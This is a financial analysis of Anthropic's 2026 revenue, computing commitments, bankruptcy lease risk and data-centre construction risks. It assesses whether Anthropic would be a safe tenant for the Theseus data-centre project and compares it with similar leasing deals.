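Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its operating result went from a profit to a loss. The table gives revenue and operating result in billions of dollars. The operating result excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of Anthropic's own securities.

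| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | −0.6 |

Computing is by far Anthropic's largest cost. It came to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, down from 160% in 2025. In the second quarter it was about 48% of revenue. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the half-year.

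Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items, according to Rijo. It recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, and it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. The short-term spending is somewhat reassuring for a landlord, because it shows how badly Anthropic needs more long-term capacity.

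Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year is an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, it had to record a larger liability, although it paid out no money. In the first half, these changes in value made up $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion loss.

Cash is a better measure of a tenant's ability to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $91.6 billion, about $12 billion more than it had been sure of two days earlier, because the banks running the sale bought all 147 million extra shares on which they held an option. Oreskovic reported that seven business partners, including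 Google and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares. That sale has closed too.

These sums total about $249 billion, less fees and whatever Anthropic has since spent. Anthropic could also sell more shares. Raising another $50 billion at the offer price would increase the number of shares by about 3%. After an 80% fall in the price, when landlords would have more reason to worry about the rent, the increase would be about 17%, and investors might refuse to buy at all.

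### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Journalists have published very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The main reason is that they counted different contracts on different dates.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases, at 30 June |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed but not started, at 30 June |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of computing deals, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for later capacity |
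| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases |
| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September |

Global Data Center Hub warns that the two figures for 30 June overlap, so adding them would count some obligations twice. Both had grown very fast since the end of 2025, when purchase commitments were $54.6 billion and leases that had not started were $50.2 billion.

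Forlini, the source of the $542 billion to $567 billion range, dates the $417 billion of deals to 31 December 2025. But Anthropic's commitments on that date were no more than about $105 billion, so the $417 billion probably includes agreements from 2026. The rest of her range matches an estimate for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments.

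The total of up to $750 billion comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The highest figure is the most recent, which Anthropic gave in an amendment on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments for computing that this figure excludes. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

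Theseus would be a small part of this. At the worked example's rent, three gigawatts would cost Anthropic about $3.2 billion a year, or 5% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could easily afford that rent alone, but its other contracts could use up the money it needs to pay Theseus.

### How fast revenue has to grow

Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. The rest falls between 2031 and 2045, at an average of $30 billion a year.

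Anthropic made a small profit in the second quarter while spending roughly half its revenue on computing. If it can spend half its revenue on these commitments, it would need revenue of $141 billion in the first year and $234 billion in each later year. The table compares two growth paths, in billions of dollars, both starting from third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

| | Growth of 25% a year | Growth of 60% a year |
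|---|---|---|
| Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | 78 | 92 |
| Revenue, October 2027 to December 2030 | 416 | 883 |
| Half of total revenue | 247 | 487 |
| Committed payments to the end of 2030 | 452 | 452 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −205 | +36 |

Anthropic would break even over the whole period if its revenue grew about 56% a year. That is far slower than its recent growth, but Anthropic would have to sustain it for more than four years. By the end of 2030 it would be taking in about $450 billion a year, compared with Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year.

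Even on the fast path, Anthropic would owe $70.7 billion in the first year, when half of its revenue would be $46 billion. Its $249 billion in cash would more than cover that gap. The cash would also cover the whole $205 billion shortfall on the slow path, but only $44 billion would be left. If revenue stopped growing, the cash would run out in about the spring of 2030.

These calculations are rough because they leave out new contracts, the estimated payments outside the total, and any further share sales. They also assume that Anthropic's other costs never take more than half its revenue, which would be hard if customers started paying less. Still, Anthropic seems unlikely to miss rent payments in the next two years. The risk is greatest from about 2029, when Anthropic would have used up most of its cash on the slow path. By then, a Theseus site could have been open for only a year or two.

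After 2030, Anthropic will probably pay much more than the lower average of $30 billion a year, because it will need new chips by then and has not ordered most of them yet.

Anthropic's capacity plans imply a similar growth rate. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (2026) shows capacity growing from 5 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 15 in 2028. To earn as much per gigawatt then as it does now, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. Revenue would reach $195 billion by the end of 2028 on the 60% path, but only $112 billion on the 25% path, where each gigawatt would earn 45% less than it does today.

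Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. That means he saw about a 10% chance that growth would be worse than planned. This would be a modest risk for a shareholder, but a 10% chance of default is high for a landlord who expects a bond-like income. Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed most of its present commitments, and it isn't clear that the same caution applied to those.

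### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

The best argument for Anthropic as a tenant is how much its existing customers have increased their spending. At the end of September its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers had each paid over $1 million in the previous 12 months, so the loss of a few would not ruin it.

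Computing power is also still scarce, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep paying its rent. According to Vaughan in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, Anthropic is pressing its partners to open sites sooner because every extra server could be "wildly profitable".

But about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice, Kahn reports. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own purchase commitments were almost 25 times as large. Anthropic has started to offer discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend, which would make its income steadier but lower the price it gets.

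Anthropic also has little room to cut prices. Its operating profit in the second quarter was 8.4% of revenue, so if customers had bought the same amount at prices 9% lower, it would have made a loss. People often use more AI when it is cheaper, but that takes more computing power. A price war would be most likely if the shortage of computing power ended. Anthropic would then still owe the rents it agreed to during the shortage, while its competitors could rent new capacity for less.

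Competition may already have slowed Anthropic's growth. Mowshowitz calls the third quarter's growth disappointing and attributes it mainly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with those of OpenAI and others at the time, though he also mentions customers' concerns about how one model handled their data and a possible summer lull. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter. Growth of almost half in three months is still fast, but the slowdown shows that customers do respond when a competitor's model improves, and a landlord with a 20-year lease has to expect that to happen several times.

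Anthropic could cancel some of its contracts if it ran short of money. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Cancelling would save $15 billion a year and leave more for rent, but Anthropic would lose the computing power. By contrast, it has signed a 20-year lease with the developer TeraWulf for about 401 MW in Kentucky. It is unknown whether Theseus's leases will contain an exit clause.

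### Why large companies might rescue Anthropic

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom have a reason to help Anthropic through a bad year because, as shareholders or suppliers, they would all lose money if it failed. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. According to capefearadvisors, Amazon has also described a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power and ends 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would be May 2029. Anthropic can now repay the loans in shares, so using the facility would not leave it with more debt to pay alongside the rent.

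Theseus may not receive such help. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, lenders supplied nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic would use, with conditional promises of support from Broadcom and Google. The promises cover those particular deals. They also suggest that the lenders did not want to rely on Anthropic alone. But the lenders agreed to much of this financing early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, and they might ask for less protection now.

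A large backer would also choose which parts of Anthropic to save. Google or Amazon might want its models and staff but already have enough data centres. If either company bought a failing Anthropic, it could be a much safer tenant at the sites it wanted, but it might try to get out of the other leases.

### The training delay of November 2026

Dario Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted more time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), and said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it has better filters against misuse.

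Neither decision reduces the rent. Anthropic can use idle training capacity to serve customers, as long as their demand exceeds what it can supply.

The effect on revenue is harder to judge. Suppose the delay sets Anthropic's growth back six weeks and the company never catches up. On the 60% path, its revenue would then be about 5% lower at every later date, too little to worry a landlord much. The pause in releases could reduce revenue more because it has no end date. If competitors kept releasing better models for a year while Anthropic did not, customers who pay by use could quickly switch.

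The announcement also shows that Anthropic is willing to give up some revenue for safety. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but a longer delay at Anthropic now seems more likely than it did in October. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be speeding up its progress enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. Rijo notes that this could bring extra safety rules into force.

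Governments or courts could also impose a delay. Amodei has proposed a law that would let the US government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. EconoTimes reported that California nonprofits asked a court in November to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems.

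A rule that imposed a long pause on the whole industry could make Anthropic less likely to default than a delay at Anthropic alone, because its competitors would have to wait too and it would be less likely to lose customers. But a default could cost the landlord more, because all of these companies might need less space for training, which would make it harder to find another tenant.

The first effect on Theseus may be that it builds less. It had no known leases by early December, and Anthropic can still sign fewer or later ones if it expects to train more slowly. The owners would lose some planned profit, but much less than they would if Anthropic signed leases and then failed to pay.

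### What happens to a lease in bankruptcy

If Anthropic ran out of money, it would probably file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Its landlords could not evict it just for filing, even if the leases said they could. Section 365 of the Code would let Anthropic choose whether to keep or reject each lease.

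Anthropic could keep the lease if it paid any missed rent and showed that it could pay in future. It could also transfer the lease to another company that showed it could pay, usually even if the lease forbade transfers. The owners might then end up with a stronger tenant at the same rent.

It could instead reject the lease, giving the building back and leaving the landlord with a claim for damages. A tenant of business premises has 120 days to decide, and the court can add another 90. Any further extension needs the landlord's consent. The tenant must generally keep paying rent while it decides. In the worked example, 210 days' rent would come to about $62 million, almost enough to pay the project's interest for a year.

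Section 502(b)(6) caps the landlord's claim for future rent on a rejected lease. The landlord can claim rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is longer, up to a maximum of three years. It can also claim missed rent. The table applies the cap to the worked example's $108 million a year. It ignores yearly rent increases, which courts do not all treat the same way.

| Situation | Years left | Maximum claim for future rent |
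|---|---|---|
| 20-year lease, rejected after 2 years | 18 | $292 million |
| 15-year lease, rejected after 2 years | 13 | $211 million |
| 20-year lease, rejected after 12 years | 8 | $130 million |
| 20-year lease, rejected after 15 years | 5 | $108 million |

The cap's effect depends on how quickly the owners find another tenant. Suppose Anthropic rejects a 20-year lease after two years. If a new tenant moves in at once and pays 10% less, the owners lose $194 million over the remaining 18 years and can claim all of it. If the building stays empty for two years and then rents for 30% less, they lose $734 million but can claim only $292 million.

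The owners would probably not receive even that, because lenders with claims on particular assets are paid first. The cap also applies only to leases of real estate, so a cloud company with a long contract for computing could claim its full loss. If Anthropic's unsecured creditors claimed $300 billion and had $30 billion to share, each would get 10 cents on the dollar. The owners' $292 million claim would bring them $29 million, about three months' rent.

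A guarantee can improve the owners' position. Most courts apply the cap only to the bankrupt tenant, so a solvent guarantor can owe the landlord the full amount it promised. The partners could also write the agreement as a contract for data-centre services, and the owners could then argue that the cap did not apply. But a court would look at what Anthropic received, and an agreement that dedicates a whole building to one company looks very much like a lease.

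The owners are more likely to be paid if Anthropic wants to keep the building. Chips and servers cost about $15 million per MW, or roughly $3 million per MW a year over five years before interest, compared with net rent of $1.08 million in the worked example. If Anthropic stopped paying that rent, it could no longer use equipment that costs almost three times as much. Moving the equipment would take time and require another building with enough power.

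This protection is strongest just after Anthropic has installed new chips and weakest when a five-year chip lease is about to end. If Anthropic went bankrupt with too much space, it would probably keep its cheapest and most efficient sites and reject the leases on the others. If Theseus charged a higher rent to make up for Anthropic's weak credit, Anthropic would be more likely to give up Theseus's buildings.

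## Whether the sites can be built on time and let again if the tenant leaves

If Anthropic gave up a Theseus building, the owners' loss would depend on what another tenant would pay for it. But the owners have to finish the building first, and they may be starting from land with no power connection or permits.

### Land, power and equipment

A data centre can take more than four years to go from land purchase to operation, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Theseus partners were still looking for sites in August 2026, so a first building on bare land might not open until about the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue grew by only 25% a year, the company would have used up most of its present cash by then. A slow start would at least let the owners see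 several more years of Anthropic's accounts before spending most of their money. They could save time by buying land that already has a grid connection, which some companies now sell at a profit.

The grid connection is often the slowest part of building a data centre. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. Speculative projects lengthen the queue. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. The SemiAnalysis researchers think 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand in the queue will never appear.

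Many developers therefore plan to generate their own power, mostly from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. Anthropic is doing the same at some of its sites. Hong's *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026) reports that it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, which should become available within two years. That is $2 million per megawatt, a sixth of the cost of the building in the worked example. Nobody has said whether any of the generators will go to Theseus.

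On-site gas power avoids the grid queue, but it needs a pipeline and an air-pollution permit. Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico had trouble with both. The developer designed two gas plants, each just under the emissions limit at which stricter rules apply, and state officials found that both could exceed it. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the officials ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells in April, but those also need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect delivery in 2029.

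Electrical equipment is also slow to arrive. Most critical items take more than a year, and several large manufacturers have sold out of their main products for the next three to four years. Buyers pay a deposit to keep their place in the queue, typically 10% to 15% of the price for on-site power systems. Owners may have to pay this before a bank will lend to them, which favours investors with as much cash as GIC and Macquarie's clients.

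Skilled labour is scarce enough to threaten even well-funded projects backed by large technology companies, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Some developers respond by paying high wages and housing workers on site, or by buying factory-made modules that need less assembly.

### How many projects run late

Developers planned to open 110 data centres in 2025. Semafor reported that 26% of them ran late and another 10% quietly got new target dates. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that the research firm Currence expects 30% to 50% of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 to miss its date. In July, Currence could find construction under way on only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year.

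Knuhtsen and colleagues had already rejected a similar estimate in June. They found that two large cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, and that many of the supposedly late projects were announcements without financing or equipment. Their own forecast for leased capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months. CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!* explains that Sightline Climate, the source of the estimate they rejected, has since renamed itself Currence, so both pessimistic estimates come from the same firm.

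SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so it is hardly neutral. But Currence does seem to have missed some construction, judging by its own figures. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so if builders had not started on 11 of the 16 gigawatts by July, more than two thirds of the year's capacity would be late.

Currence expects developers to build only about half of the capacity they have announced in the United States. SemiAnalysis considers a project much safer once it has at least two of land, a source of power, and permits. Theseus has not announced any of these for any site, so its projects belong in the riskier group for now, although its owners have more money and experience than most newcomers.

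Projects with a tenant can run late too. Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, mostly at Denton in Texas, but bad weather, permit problems and a redesign for new Nvidia chips delayed the work. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the AI cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. Its first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months instead of four, which is still fast for the industry.

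Developers seldom publish cost overruns on individual sites. The best public guide is still the 21% rise in average building costs since late 2024.

### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of their noise, water use, air pollution and effect on electricity bills. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). In the second quarter they disrupted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

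In the first quarter, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide bans or pauses on data centre construction, according to Data Center Watch. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that New York passed a one-year pause on permits for large sites, and that a developer withdrew a 250 MW project in North Carolina after protests and a change in zoning rules.

The dollar totals exaggerate the damage, because they combine delays with cancellations and use the announced value of each project. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents mostly stop projects that are still only plans and rarely stop one that has funding. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. A developer who expects to lose a vote often withdraws early and applies somewhere else.

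This is fairly reassuring for Theseus. If a county turned it away, the owners would lose the money spent on studies, lawyers and perhaps an option on the land, along with a year or more. They would lose far more if opponents stopped the project after the owners had ordered equipment. Opponents can also delay a well-funded project, as they did in New Mexico.

### Who pays for delays and overruns

Contracts differ, but developers commonly divide the risks like this:

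| Problem | Who usually pays |
|---|---|
| The builder is slow or has underestimated its costs | Builder, up to a limit, if the contract has a fixed price |
| The tenant changes the design | Tenant |
| A storm stops work | Builder gets more time, and the owners pay the extra interest |
| The utility connects the site late | Owners, unless the tenant must start paying on a fixed date |
| Officials refuse a permit | Owners |
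| Fuel for on-site power becomes dearer | Tenant, if the lease passes the cost on |

The compensation a builder pays for finishing late rarely covers a long delay. If the builder of the 100 MW site owed at most 5% of a $900 million contract, the $45 million would replace only five months' rent. Builders also charge more for a fixed-price contract, and when labour is short they can refuse to offer one.

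The owners thus keep most of the risk from utilities and governments, which cause many of the worst delays. They can limit their losses by delaying heavy spending until they have power and permits, but then they may lose their place in the queue for equipment.

Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's contracts elsewhere pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. This protects the landlord from high gas prices as long as Anthropic can pay, but it makes the site more expensive for Anthropic to keep.

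A late site also hurts the tenant, which may have to rent costly short-term computing power. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted the prospectus to show how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity was under construction and who would pay if it arrived late, questions that also apply to Theseus.

### Anthropic's electricity promise

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause for consumers. It will pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, including the share that utilities would normally charge to other customers. It will also try to bring enough new power generation online to match its use. Until then, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and will cover that amount. It is investing in systems that reduce a site's power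 use when the grid is under strain.

The promise applies to sites Anthropic develops with partners, and Macquarie and its partners confirmed that it covers Theseus. For space in existing data centres, Anthropic said only that it was exploring what to do. Anthropic therefore takes on a cost at a new Theseus site that it might avoid by renting space in an existing data centre.

Grid upgrades are the easier part to measure, because a utility can list the lines and substations that a new site needs and knows what it paid for them. It is harder to divide the cost of a line that also serves a new factory or replaces old equipment. Customers in seven eastern and midwestern states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades that utilities made for data centres between 2022 and 2024, according to the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute.

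The effect on market prices is even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the site. Comparing prices before and after it opened would be misleading. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale power near some data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier, but fuel prices and the rest of the grid also changed in those years.

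A better method is to model the regional power market twice, with and without the site. If the modelled increase in the wholesale price were $1 per megawatt-hour, and other customers used 100 million megawatt-hours a year, Anthropic would owe $100 million a year. For a one-gigawatt site at the worked example's rent, that would add about 9% to what Anthropic pays the landlord. If the true increase were $3, covering it would add 28%.

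The estimated price increase from a site also depends on the order in which the model adds the sites, because extra demand usually raises prices more when the market is already tight. Ten new sites might together raise the price by $10, with the first adding 20 cents and the last $3. If each company paid as though its site had come first, consumers would recover only $2 of the $10. Anthropic's promise has no formula for dividing such effects among companies, and no end date.

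Anthropic will pay for the grid upgrades through its monthly electricity charges. If a utility spread the cost over 20 years and Anthropic left after five, three quarters would still be unpaid. Unless the utility had taken a deposit or a guarantee, it would have to charge its other customers or try to collect from the site's owners. Theseus should find out in advance whether the utility could collect from the owners.

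The promise should help with officials who worry mainly about electricity bills. In North Carolina, one resident asked who pays for infrastructure improvements, and Anthropic can now answer that it does. But this gives Theseus little advantage over its rivals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar commitments, and Plautz (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that the White House was discussing one with large technology companies. Opposition continued to grow after these promises.

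The promise to pay for electricity also does nothing about water, noise or air pollution. A site with its own gas plant puts less strain on the grid but gives neighbours another reason to object. Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's computing could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. Worland (2026) notes in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* that the company says little about the climate effects of its plans. The promise probably makes approval somewhat more likely, but it would be unwise to pay more for land because of it.

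### What lasts and what wears out

Once a site is open, its residual value depends on which parts a new tenant could use. The lifespans below for the building's parts are rough engineering estimates.

| Part | Useful life | Use to a new tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | No fixed limit | High while power is scarce |
| Shell | 30–50 years | High, if the floors can carry the new equipment |
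| Electrical systems | 15–30 years | Good, if they can supply enough power to each rack |
| Cooling | 15–20 years | Depends on the new tenant's chips |
| Accelerators | 3–7 years | Probably none, because their owner would remove them |

Cooling and electrical systems can become outdated well before they wear out, because each generation of chips tends to use more power in less space. Fans can cool a traditional rack that uses 10 kilowatts. At 100 kilowatts, air cannot easily carry the heat away, so engineers cool the chips with liquid instead, which requires pumps, pipes and heat exchangers.

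Suppose a 10 MW hall holds 100 racks of 100 kW each. If later chips need 300 kW per rack, the same hall can power only 33 racks. The owner can still sell 10 MW, but the hall's cables and pipes must bring three times as much power and cooling to each rack. Core Scientific had to redesign its Texas buildings for new chips before the buildings had opened.

A refit for a new tenant can cost the owners as much as a large rent cut. At $3 million per MW, refitting the 100 MW site would cost $300 million. Repaying that over 15 years at 7.5% would cost $34 million a year. After that expense, the owners would earn about as much from a new tenant paying the full $108 million a year as from one who took the building as it was and paid about 30% less.

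Liquid cooling can also fail in ways that air cooling does not. In January 2026, winter weather damaged the liquid cooling at a large Texas site used by OpenAI and Oracle, taking its data centres offline for a few days, according to the newsletter PowerStack.

Anthropic uses four families of chips and chooses them late, so it has good reason to ask for a building that can hold any of them. Such a building would be easier to let again if Anthropic left, because it would suit more AI companies than one designed around a single chip.

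Other features would deter some tenants. A site for training AI models can be far from big cities, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters for training. It may also have little backup power, since a training run can restart from its last saved point. Banks and online shops usually need short delays and constant power. If a utility connected the site on condition that it use less power when demand is high, the next tenant would probably inherit that condition. Few companies can use 100 MW in one place, so the owners might have to divide the building among smaller tenants, each with its own security and equipment.

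### Cases where a tenant withdrew

With vacancy in the main American markets near 1%, landlords have had little trouble replacing tenants. Semafor notes that Microsoft cancelled some data-centre leases in 2025. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported at the time that Google had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up in Europe, and Meta some in the United States.

In a second case, OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding the Texas site with the damaged cooling from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, but dropped the plan after disputes over financing and frequent changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs. That left the developer, Crusoe, without its expected tenant for the extra 800 MW, but PowerStack reported that Meta showed interest immediately.

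These cases are encouraging, but in both of them strong companies were competing for space, and much of the capacity was still being planned, so a new tenant could change the design cheaply. They give little evidence of how easily a landlord could re-let a finished building, full of pipes and cables for somebody else's equipment, after its only tenant had gone bankrupt. No well-known example of that exists yet at the scale Theseus is likely to build.

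### How far scarce power protects the owners

Supporters argue that a site with electricity will always find a tenant, because a competitor would otherwise have to wait years for its own connection. This would probably be true if Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI or Google.

Even then, on-site gas generation limits how much extra a competitor would pay for an existing grid connection. If the competitor could buy generators at Anthropic's price of $2 million per MW and have them within two years, it would not pay much more for the connection than the combined cost of the generators, their fuel and the wait. The limit is higher where pipelines are full or air permits are hard to get.

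The owners must also control the power supply. If Anthropic signed the contract with the utility, the owners would need the right to take it over. If Anthropic owned the gas generators, its creditors might sell them and leave the building without electricity. The Theseus partners have not said publicly how they will handle either problem.

If demand for AI computing fell everywhere, the shortage of power would no longer protect the owners. JLL expects nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2030, which would double the world's capacity. If demand grew by only half as much, about 50 of 200 gigawatts would stand empty, a vacancy rate of 25%. Developers would cancel some projects before that happened, and S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* already expects that some planned projects may not be built. But owners usually finish buildings they have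 half paid for, so supply would keep growing for a year or two after demand weakened.

Anthropic is also more likely to leave in a slump than in a boom. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of a slump during the lease, and that Anthropic would give up its building in half of all slumps but only 5% of the time if demand stayed strong. The overall chance of losing the tenant would be 14%, and about 70% of that risk would come from slumps. Today's low vacancy is a poor guide to how easily the owners could let the building again, because they would most likely be looking for a tenant when other landlords were doing the same.

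### Five-year chips in a 20-year building

Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20. Anthropic therefore has to decide at about years 5, 10 and 15 whether to refill the building with new chips, and an empty building is much easier to give up in a bankruptcy or renegotiation.

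The chip lenders take less long-term risk than the owners of the buildings. They expect their money back within five years, they can sell the chips if Anthropic stops paying, and some also have a guarantee. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that one company borrowed to buy chips for Anthropic, according to capefearadvisors. Building owners need rent for three or four times as long and may have no guarantor.

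Power contracts create a similar problem. A gas plant or a grid upgrade needs a buyer for decades, so its developer asks for a take-or-pay contract. If Theseus signed one, it would have to keep paying for electricity after Anthropic left. If Anthropic signed it, the power company would bear that risk and would probably want a guarantee. Anthropic has already guaranteed one landlord's power purchases, for up to $500 million. That guarantee moves the risk to Anthropic, but it would be worth little if Anthropic failed.

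The owners' debt could add to the difficulty, because recent data-centre bonds often fall due after five years. If both the loan and the chip lease began when the building opened, the owners would have to refinance just as Anthropic was deciding whether to buy new chips. Lenders would charge more or wait for Anthropic's decision. Theseus could avoid this by borrowing for seven years or more, or by getting Anthropic to order its next chips before the old lease ended.

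## How comparable deals share out the risk, and what they show about the market

Theseus's partners have not published any lease, loan or guarantee. Other landlords of AI companies have published more, usually because they are publicly traded or needed to sell bonds. Their deals give some idea of which risks Theseus's owners will keep and which they could pay someone else to take.

### Five deals compared

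Two 20-year leases come closest to what Theseus plans. TeraWulf (2026), a bitcoin miner that now builds data centres, announced in July that Anthropic would rent a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for about $19 billion over the term. On 10 August, the day of the Theseus announcement, Riot Platforms (2026), another bitcoin miner, announced a $9.1 billion lease in Rockdale, Texas. Riot described the tenant only as a "leading frontier AI lab", but The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report naming Anthropic.

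TeraWulf also owns Lake Mariner, a campus in New York State where Fluidstack took three ten-year leases in 2025, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). The fourth deal covers only chips. In June the investment firm Apollo led the financing of a company that buys accelerators and leases them to Anthropic (Apollo, 2026). The last deal, to finance a campus that OpenAI hopes to build in southern Ohio, was still under discussion when *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* described it.

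| Deal | Owner | Tenant | Size | Lease | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville | TeraWulf | Anthropic | 401 MW | 20 years | About $5 billion of $6 billion (planned) |
| Rockdale | Riot | Reportedly Anthropic | 191 MW | 20 years | $573 million interim loan in August |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | Fluidstack | Over 360 MW | 10 years | $3.2 billion of bonds, share of cost unclear |
| Chip leases | Company set up by an Apollo unit | Anthropic | Chips for over 1,000 MW | 5 years | About $35 billion, plus some equity |
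| Southern Ohio | Not settled | OpenAI | 10,000 MW | Not settled | Up to $500 billion |

| Deal | Credit support | Who bears the residual value | Who supplies the accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville | Google, for a limited time | TeraWulf | Anthropic |
| Rockdale | Riot was still arranging it in August | Riot | Probably the tenant |
| Lake Mariner | Google, for $3.2 billion | TeraWulf, after only ten years | Probably the tenant |
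| Chip leases | Broadcom, for about $29 billion of the debt | Owners and junior lenders, then Broadcom | The leasing company |
| Southern Ohio | Nvidia may guarantee up to $250 billion | Not settled | Not settled |

All five projects have a financially stronger company backing the tenant or have sought one. By June, Anthropic had signed preliminary agreements to lease more than a dozen American data centres and had discussed having Google guarantee the rent, according to *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (Babu, 2026). Google already guarantees $44 billion of rent for all tenants, according to The Next Web. Theseus would be unusual if it borrowed heavily without a guarantor.

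The two 20-year leases are also the best available guide to what Anthropic pays. Their contract value averages $2.37 million per MW a year at Hawesville and $2.38 million at Rockdale. If both rents rise by 3% a year, they start at about $1.77 million per MW, or $147 per kilowatt a month. That is more than the $129 JLL reported for large leases in mid-2025, but rents have risen since then.

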